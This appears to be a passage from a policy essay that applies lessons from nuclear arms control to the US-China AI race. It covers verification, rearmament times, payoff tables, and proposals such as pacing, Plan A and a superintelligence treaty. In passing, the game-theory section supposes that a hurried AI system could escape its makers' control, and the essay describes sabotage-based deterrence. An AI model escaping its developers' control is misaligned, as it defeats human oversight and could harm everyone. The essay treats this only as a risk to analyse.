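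The modest scope of the 1972 agreements left both countries free to keep fitting several warheads to each missile, and soon after the summit Nixon asked Congress to pay for new long-range weapons. Sceptics of arms control can point to this. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible when one side wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. The 1972 agreements count against so strong a claim. They did little to slow the growth in warheads, but they capped launchers and nearly stopped a race in missile defence, even though American officials did not think Moscow shared their aims.

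SALT I is compatible with Stumpf's rule because the 1972 agreements left both countries able to destroy each other, so neither had to feel safe before signing. South Africa, in contrast, gave up all its bombs. The more protection a bargain removes, the more the threat probably has to ease beforehand. Libya and Ukraine disarmed without waiting for the threat to ease, but Libya had no nuclear weapons to lose and Ukraine could not fire the ones on its soil.

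### A leader's decision, and weapons of little use

Stumpf thinks rollback lasts only when a country's leader makes a fundamental political decision, and that technical or military reasoning is not enough. Leaders made such a decision in nearly every case in the table, including most of the failures, so it seems to help start an exit but not to make it safe.

The decision also affects how inspections go. Kerr concludes from South Africa and Libya that voluntary steps are very good at producing confidence, while coercion has serious limits. Both governments gave inspectors more access than they had to, while Iraq obstructed the inspections the Security Council imposed. But a government that volunteers has usually already made up its mind, so its openness may be a result of that decision. If so, other governments could not get the same result by asking an unwilling state to be more open.

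States gave up weapons more easily once the weapons had lost their value. South Africa, Libya and Ukraine all surrendered weapons or programmes that could do little for them at the time, but only South Africa fared well afterwards. A weapon's uselessness explains why its owner gives it up, but not how neighbouring states will then behave.

### Counting, small steps and slow breakouts

In all four of the better outcomes, the other side or the inspectors could count at least part of what mattered. But counting alone did not make an exit safe. Ukraine handed over every warhead, and inspectors measured Iran's uranium closely until the deal collapsed.

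The importance of counting the other side's weapons is also hard to prove. In January 1964 Washington proposed a verified freeze on long-range weapons, much like the one the two sides accepted in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the earlier failure to poor satellites, while NTI says Moscow refused because the United States had far more of these weapons. By 1972 the satellites had improved and the Soviet Union had more silos than the United States, so comparing the two proposals cannot show which change was decisive.

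Some successful exits and some failed ones were made in small steps. Iran exceeded its nuclear limits gradually, which gave other governments years of warning, but a bargain made in stages protects its parties only if somebody is ready to respond to a violation at each stage.

A slow breakout helps in the same way. The United States and Britain had time to start larger battleships after Japan left the naval treaties, whereas North Korea's stored plutonium left little time for anything but a hurried deal or a war. Slow breakouts did not save the Iranian deal, because the United States left it before anyone had broken out.

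### Who was still safe afterwards?

The difference that best separates the safe exits from the disasters is what protected each government once the weapons were gone. The Soviet Union still had its nuclear arsenal, South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and Argentina and Brazil gave up the same option together. Ukraine had a stronger neighbour with claims on its territory and no ally obliged to fight for it. A government can ask what will protect it before it disarms. Whether it then stayed safe cannot count as a cause, because that is close to the definition of a safe exit.

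These conditions do not explain why bargains last. The parties to New START met nearly all of them, and neither attacked the other, yet they let the treaty expire without a successor. Weisiger points out that both sides must be open in principle to a deal before the problem of enforcing it arises, and they must stay open afterwards. The nuclear deal with Iran lost American support when the presidency changed hands, which is another example of the commitment problem. Argentina and Brazil did better partly because their joint agency gave officials in both countries a continuing interest in the arrangement.

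### Did trust or verification come first?

Arms control agreements with independent verification cluster in particular periods. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. They found 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40 per cent of all the agreements had no oversight. They conclude that strict verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides are very vulnerable, and that the opportunity for it has passed for now.

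The dates fit that conclusion but do not prove it. Wan and colleagues also write that the most durable inspection systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from hidden cheating and no other way to detect it. Such rivals need inspectors because they don't trust each other. The drop after the 1990s may also have happened because governments had just agreed to inspections of chemical weapons and long-range missiles and had less left to negotiate.

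The history of the INF Treaty suggests a different order. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not safely accept the same from Soviet inspectors. From 1986 it worked on narrower methods, such as a sensor at one factory gate. Political change in Moscow made inspections possible, but negotiators also had to make them less revealing. Trust played little part, and Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes Reagan's advisers still arguing over whether the Soviet leaders meant to cooperate in September 1987, three months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty.

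Vaynman argues that such doubts make agreements more likely. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal. Political upheaval in the rival state makes the government less sure, so a closely inspected deal becomes worth trying. As an invented example, suppose a government gains 20 from a deal if its rival complies. It loses 30 if the rival cheats undetected, but only 5 if inspectors catch the cheating in time, which we assume they always do. It also loses 3 in revealed secrets if it admits inspectors.

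| Chance that the rival cheats | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 14.5 | Deal without inspections |
| 50% | −5 | 4.5 | Deal with inspections |
| 90% | −25 | −5.5 | No deal |

A new leader who lowers the other government's estimate of the chance of cheating from 90 to 50 per cent makes the inspected deal worthwhile, although that government still thinks cheating as likely as not. Vaynman has collected about 225 agreements since 1713 to test the argument statistically. The argument is almost too easy to confirm in single cases, because one country or the other has usually had a recent change of leader or outbreak of unrest.

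Inspections can also fail to produce trust. Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that other governments mostly make a political judgement about whether a country has really decided to disarm, and that technical findings can at best support that judgement. The United Nations lifted its sanctions on South Africa in October 1993, a month after the inspectors' favourable verdict, but by Forden's account inspectors did not measure the last drum of low-enriched uranium until 2011. In 1997 the IAEA reported a similarly coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear past, with some gaps, but Washington did not accept it as proof that the danger was over.

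In most of these cases, a political change made verification acceptable, and verification let governments act on that change without having to trust each other. Argentina and Brazil are a partial exception, because their scientists and presidents had got to know each other before the two countries agreed to inspections.

### How to make rearming slow

Nobody can make a country forget that nuclear weapons are possible, so no disarmament is completely irreversible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree that depends on a state's capacity and intention to rearm. Disarmament is easiest to reverse when a state has taken its bombs apart but kept the pieces. It is harder once the state has also closed its weapons factories, and hardest once it has also given up the civilian reactors and fuel plants that could help it start again.

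Much of the capacity to build nuclear weapons depends on people's skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections and found that designers rely on tacit knowledge, practical skills that they learn on the job and cannot fully write down. If design stopped and no younger generation learned these skills, a later programme would have to reinvent some of them. Ritchie finds early signs of such a loss in the United States in the 1990s, when nuclear careers became less attractive and laboratories lost experienced staff. The government then took steps to reverse the decline.

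The argument is weaker for simple bombs. Stumpf thinks a reasonably advanced industrial country can enrich uranium and build a crude weapon, and South Africa kept the uranium from its weapons. Its decision to disarm would have been easier to reverse than the destruction of six bombs suggests.

Rebuilding has to take longer than a rival needs to notice and respond. Suppose a state could rearm in 3 months if it kept its bomb parts, in 2 years if it kept only its factories and in 8 years if it kept neither. A rival that needs 3 months to notice and 12 more to respond is in danger only in the first case. The two sides' rebuilding times also have to be similar. If one could rearm in 2 years and the other in 8, the faster one could have the weapon to itself for 6 years.

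Some strategists would have disarmed states deter each other with this ability to rebuild. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the former American official Christopher Ford doubts a state could quickly relearn such complex work. The idea is also risky because in a crisis each side would have reason to start rebuilding first. Participants at a conference described in Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) preferred to make rearming so slow and expensive that no politician would choose it. They also wanted to find new work for weapons scientists, perhaps as inspectors of other countries.

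It is harder to ensure that a government won't want to rearm than to remove its ability to do so. Ritchie suggests that people may come to see a weapon as shameful, as they now see slavery, and that this would restrain a government that could easily afford to rearm. South Africa offers some support for this, since its later governments took pride in the country's disarmament. But a government that feels threatened again might still decide to rearm.

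### Few cases, hindsight and luck

Eleven cases are too few to settle which of seven conditions matter. Even if each condition is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, and most of those combinations have never occurred. The cases are also not independent, because the end of the Cold War affected South Africa, Ukraine and the verified treaties of the 1990s. The Wilton Park participants warned against relying too much on case studies because each reflects its own country and time.

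The selection of cases is also skewed. It leaves out bargains that governments never reached, like the freeze proposed in 1964, and an undiscovered violation would make a failure look like a success. In 2010 most observers would have counted Libya and Ukraine as successes, but hindsight makes it tempting to conclude that their safety was always in doubt.

Chance also played a part. Brazil might have been slower to improve relations with Argentina if Neves had become president instead of Sarney. A more competent Soviet coup in August 1991 might have stopped the START I reductions before most of them had begun.

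## Does the AI rivalry meet those conditions?

In late 2026 the United States and China are discussing the dangers of AI while their companies compete to build the most capable systems. The talks have not limited anything so far, and several of the conditions that made it safe to exit earlier standoffs are missing.

### Where the two countries stand

American companies lead Chinese ones by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap has since narrowed on general tests of ability. These tests compare only publicly available models, so they don't measure any lead that American laboratories hold in unreleased ones. The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United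 States had about three quarters of the capacity of the large AI computing clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Chinese companies have stayed close with far fewer chips, so a lead in compute does not translate directly into a lead in time.

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the restrictions have become part of the wider trade dispute. In May 2026 The Next Web reported that Washington had cleared Chinese buyers to purchase Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, but that none had shipped. Chinese exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, were still about half their earlier level. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over the chip rules in November. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

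Private companies do most frontier AI work in both countries. Governments built the nuclear arsenals and could dismantle them by order, but an agreement on AI would have to bind firms such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which have their own investors and customers. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections burden a state less where private firms own the plants and the press is free. That would favour the United States, although its AI companies guard their methods as closely as Brazil guarded its centrifuges.

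### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. According to aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, the meeting led to an agreement later that year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, and formal talks then stopped for two years. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session of the restarted talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

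Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
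|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House says both sides agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security before the summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear what each side would have to tell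 the other.

Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The hotline dealt with a simpler problem, because both governments knew what a missile launch was and neither could hide one for long. A government that reported a dangerous AI incident would be admitting a weakness its rival might never have noticed, such as a stolen model or one its developers could not control. Without agreed definitions, it could easily persuade itself that an embarrassing event did not count as an incident.

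It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the dialogue had begun, which could mean a meeting or only preparations for one. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and noted that nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No result is known to have been announced.

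### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)), and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

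The official Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's own, not as something the two men agreed. Bessent may have described a private understanding accurately, but it is a spoken promise that only one side has published. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the promise would work. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets in an hour is involved in every strike.

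### The seven conditions applied to AI

The earlier table of exits had no row for AI. A reasonable one for late 2026 would be:

| Case | Threat eased | Leader decided | Weapons lost value | Countable | Small steps | Slow breakout | Safe afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rivalry, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Unknown | Open |

North Korea in 1994 is the closest match in that table, which is not encouraging. The comparison is limited, though, because North Korea was a weak state bargaining with a much stronger one. The United States and China are closer to equals, like the parties to the 1972 agreements, who limited their weapons without waiting for the threat to ease.

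Relations between the presidents have warmed. The Shenzhen meeting was their third of the year, and on the same day they and the Russian president announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks (Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026)). Both governments say they want "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their statements after the May summit and concluded that they meant different things by it. Washington was promoting a set of practical deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine for the whole relationship. More importantly, each side's AI effort is meant to meet the threat from the other's, and that threat is growing.

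Trump and Xi have decided to talk, but neither has agreed to a limit. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance illustrates the commitment problem because it depends on both men staying in power, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

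### A technology that earns money

South Africa lost little by destroying its bombs because they had no use except as weapons. The same was true of the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union cut up. AI models write software and help doctors, so a government that limited them would lose those benefits even if its rival complied. This is probably the most important difference from the successful exits, in which the weapons had lost much of their value before anyone gave them up.

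Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and governments found a way to separate them from the military ones. Power reactors need much less enriched uranium than bombs do, so an agreement can cap enrichment without shutting down nuclear power. No comparable dividing line is known for AI. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so the bank can fix them can also find them for a thief. Negotiators could still limit the largest training runs, or particular military uses, without restricting most of the economy. Such a limit would hurt the companies with the most to gain from the next model, and some of them have a lot of influence over their governments.

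### Chips stay put, but models can be copied

AI chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and large data centres use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count much of this hardware, although a later section shows that technical checks face serious problems. A trained model is much harder to track because it is a file, which a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. Destroying a model would therefore prove very little, unlike destroying a missile, because the state could have kept a copy.

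Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing the file. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download.

Copying makes a ban harder to verify, because declaring every copy is close to impossible. But it also makes a lead less valuable, because the country in front cannot easily keep its advances to itself. A government that expected to lose its secrets within months would gain less from racing, but it might instead decide to guard its laboratories like missile bases, which would make inspections harder to accept.

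Small steps are possible, such as the incident channel, which resembles the concessions that Osgood recommended. Governments could go on to share test results or give notice of large training runs. But the step that matters most seems hard to divide into smaller ones. If a particular model gave its owner a decisive advantage, a side would either have that model or not, as with Powell's mountain pass.

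### How long would the other side have to respond?

Japan needed four years to build the battleship *Yamato*, but a breakout from an AI agreement could be much faster. If a company needs 5 months to train a forbidden model and the rival's spies need 3 months to notice, the rival has 2 months left to respond, half the 4 months it needs to train a match.

These figures are invented, and real ones would change with every improvement in training methods. A state would need less time if it had hidden a stock of chips before signing, or had already trained most of a model legally. The rival could protect itself by keeping its own teams and data centres ready. Both sides would then keep much of the capacity that makes them afraid of each other, as the United States and Russia did when they kept warheads in storage.

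### What would protect the side that holds back?

By the late 1960s Washington and Moscow each had missiles on submarines that a surprise attack could not destroy, which analysts call a secure second strike. A side that fell somewhat behind, or discovered that the other had cheated, could still destroy its attacker. Jervis's argument about which states can risk cooperating applies directly here, because states that could survive being cheated could also risk signing an agreement.

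AI has no equivalent of a second strike. A country whose rival obtains a far more capable system cannot restore the balance with the weaker system it already has. Some strategists want rivals to rely on the threat of sabotaging each other's AI projects, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But unlike a second strike, which can come after an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its system.

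Both countries do have nuclear weapons, however, which would still protect them from invasion. An AI lead would remove that protection only if it let one side find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or disable its command system, quickly enough to prevent retaliation. Nobody has shown or ruled out that AI could do this. While the arsenals remain secure, a country whose rival cheated on an AI agreement would risk losing markets and influence, which is serious but something a government can survive.

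The danger rises steeply if there is a large prize for finishing first. The usual argument for such a prize is that AI may take over AI research itself. A country three months ahead at that point might improve its systems faster than its rival could, until the gap became permanent. In Powell's model, a shift in power that large rules out a peaceful bargain. The argument depends on how fast the systems would improve and how long the winner could keep its methods secret. If others caught up within months by stealing or copying those methods, the prize would shrink.

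### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering early control of a new technology, the strategy of rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The review accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but defends the comparison for more limited purposes: supplying concepts for analysing a rivalry, warning against approaches that have already failed, and making bold proposals easier to take seriously. The last benefit is doubtful, since the existence of the IAEA may make an idea such as a world agency for AI sound more practical than it is.

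The National Institute for Public Policy, which distrusts arms control in general, objects that AI is an industrial capability, not a weapon that anyone can count. This is a strong objection to a treaty modelled on START I, which relied on serial numbers and warhead limits. It is a weaker objection to the nuclear comparison as a whole, because IAEA inspectors also monitor an industry. But the institute is right that AI has nothing as easy to track as uranium, except perhaps chips.

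The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the parallel is with the Cold War as a whole. In *How to Win the New Cold War* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), he urges Trump to learn from Reagan, who built up American strength and then negotiated. This advice assumes that pressure brought Moscow to the table, which the record of the 1980s only partly supports. The Soviet Union was also in decline, whereas China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for prices, so Chinese leaders have less reason than Gorbachev had to think that time is against them.

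Others doubt that the two countries are in a race with a finish line. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in important branches of science, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained many more ordinary engineers to use the new machine tools. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months matters little, and neither government has to fear a sudden defeat. The past few years fit Ding's view fairly well, since Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up without any collapse in American power. That doesn't settle the question, because people who expect a decisive moment think it is still to come.

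This disagreement affects what the dialogue should be for. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange between technical experts about shared problems such as cyberattacks, with export controls left off the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years that leads to several layers of small measures instead of one arms control treaty. Both seem realistic for now. But the modest exchange avoids the subject that divides the governments most, and it would do little if a dangerous race were really under way.

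### Is it a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Game theory can show what difference the governments' disagreement about danger makes. Suppose each side either restrains its AI development or races. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone brings the best result of all:

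| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one more point by racing than by holding back, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if neither raced. Better information about the other side's intentions does not help, because a government certain that its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Only a penalty or a reward can change the result, and applying either requires verifying whether each side has raced.

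In a stag hunt, named after the hunters in Rousseau's story, racing alone is worse than shared restraint. This might be because a hurried system could escape its makers' control and harm the winner as well:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, but a government that trusts its rival to restrain now wants to restrain too. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. In this case information and reassurance can help a lot, and a hotline or a shared safety test might be enough to raise p above that level.

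A stag hunt can still go wrong when the hunter left alone loses a lot. If the payoff from restraining while the rival races is −4 instead of 0, then p, the probability that the rival restrains, has to exceed about 83 per cent. Few governments are that sure of a rival. Without a secure retaliatory force, restraint is therefore harder even where both sides fear the technology itself.

The two governments do not clearly agree on which table describes their rivalry. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed that it must stay under human control. Xi's statements are easy to make and suit a country that is behind, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would give up. Below the level of the two leaders, there is more agreement. Clare, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed more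 than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found overlapping concerns about the transparency and reliability of AI systems. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, sees the heads of leading laboratories in both countries converging on the importance of safety. Few of these shared concerns amount to a belief that winning the race would itself be dangerous.

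To avoid a race, each government would have to fear an uncontrolled AI and believe that the other fears it too. If Washington thinks the first table describes the rivalry and Beijing thinks the second does, Washington races, and Beijing races too because it expects Washington to.

Restraint is also possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides meet repeatedly. With the numbers above, suppose that each side would respond to being cheated once by racing in every later round. Restraint is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three, because cheating gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. The United States and the Soviet Union had decades of such rounds. If one AI breakthrough could decide the contest, the side that cheated would face no later rounds, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it, just as a gunslinger in Fearon's example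 cannot retaliate once he is dead.

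## Which ways out of the AI race have been proposed?

Proposals for ending the AI race mostly repeat what earlier rivals tried. In them, one side wins, one side holds back first, both accept limits subject to inspection, both build something together, or each threatens to sabotage the other's projects. Most concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

### Staying ahead until the rival stops competing

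The American administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. President Trump has since written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a plan for winning in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The United States would build data centres and power plants quickly, keep its best chips and research secrets from China, and bring the most advanced work under government control. Once China could see that it would lose, Washington would offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

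Aschenbrenner defended this route by arguing that a country two years ahead could slow down at the critical moment and make its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but describes another argument that racers often make. Safety researchers may need more capable models to study and to help with their work, so a slower race would slow safety research too.

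The precedent is the Soviet retreat, but Moscow never faced an opponent about to gain permanent superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of racing, and by Powell's reasoning, a promise to share the benefits afterwards would not remove that danger. If winning would not bring a decisive advantage, the danger is smaller, but there is also less reason to race. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. If so, China could lose the AI race and keep competing.

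Supporters of racing can answer that China will race whatever Washington does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but doubt that China is such a rival. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that Beijing is determined to reach superintelligence first. Outsiders cannot be sure of this, and a government can change its mind quickly. The size of the American lead is a firmer objection to racing. The lead is about seven months, much nearer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years.

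### Holding back first

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) builds on a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must slow the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable.

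Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps and that governments will then require them. He wants a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He also wants Washington to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

This is the method of small concessions that Osgood proposed, and Anthropic can point to one response in the United States. It promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees, and the accord that the White House signed with AI companies in September recommended similar steps, though this does not show that Anthropic's promise caused the accord. The precedent abroad is discouraging, because Washington never matched Gorbachev's suspension of nuclear tests.

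Critics say the concession is too small to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The delay postpones one training run, but the company's research continues, so the run starts with better methods. Waiting periods do more because they recur with every new model. They still do far less than a halt, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only a little weaker. The last column here shows the delay to superintelligence, which Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated with the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The other two columns are Lifland's.

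| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These are medians from one uncertain model, calculated on the assumption that the wait applies throughout the period of fastest progress. They are still far from the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

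Amodei replies that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He is right that the delay sets Anthropic back somewhat, which makes it more informative than a speech. But it is a weak signal to China, because an American company determined to win might also take six weeks to guard its models against Chinese thieves.

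One-sided restraint makes sense only if it changes what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one, except that mutual racing is worth 2 to each side instead of 1. If China would hold back 10 per cent of the time when the United States raced, racing would be worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 to the United States. Restraint is worth 3 times the chance that China also holds back, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above about 73 per cent. Restraint by a single company is less likely to work, since its competitors at home also have to follow.

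In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

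### Negotiated limits with inspection

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, which six researchers published in July 2026 as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and everyone else behaves as they realistically would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, lays out the steps:

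1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. All research on making AI more capable becomes public.
3. From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
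4. In about 2035 they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it for years of safety research inside guarded data centres.
5. In about 2040, if the safety problem is solved, they go on to superintelligence.

The blog Planned Obsolescence calls Plan A an arms control deal at its most basic level. Plan A's nearest precedent is START I, which also set inspected limits instead of a ban. Unlike START I's limits, Plan A's are meant to rise, because its designers expect a deal that only forbids things to collapse eventually.

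AI's profits make it hard to give up, but Plan A would let businesses keep using models up to the ceiling. The AI Futures Project also thinks China would have reason to sign, because it shares some of Washington's fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. It is harder to see why Washington would accept a tie, and the story simply assumes a wise president. The project argues to that president that nobody will win by much, and that a winner who keeps control of its AI would hold a frightening amount of power.

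Critics have focused on what happens if the deal fails halfway. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a race starting in the mid-2030s would be much faster and more dangerous than one now, because the world would have many more chips and much better published methods. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a deal that holds leaves a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent if the race continues today and 40 per cent if it restarts after a collapse should want Plan A only if the chance of collapse is below one in seven. Someone who puts those risks at 70 and 80 per cent should accept it even if collapse is 86 per cent likely. Differences like these show why people who read the same plan disagree so sharply about it.

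In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which either country could destroy the other's AI data centres if their deal broke down. Neither could race far after losing its chips. This might work, but the two countries would still depend on a threat until the plan's last stage, so until then it would be only a partial way out of the race.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop much earlier. MIRI has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would first register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023, and gather them into monitored sites.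 The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to check. People could keep using today's AI.

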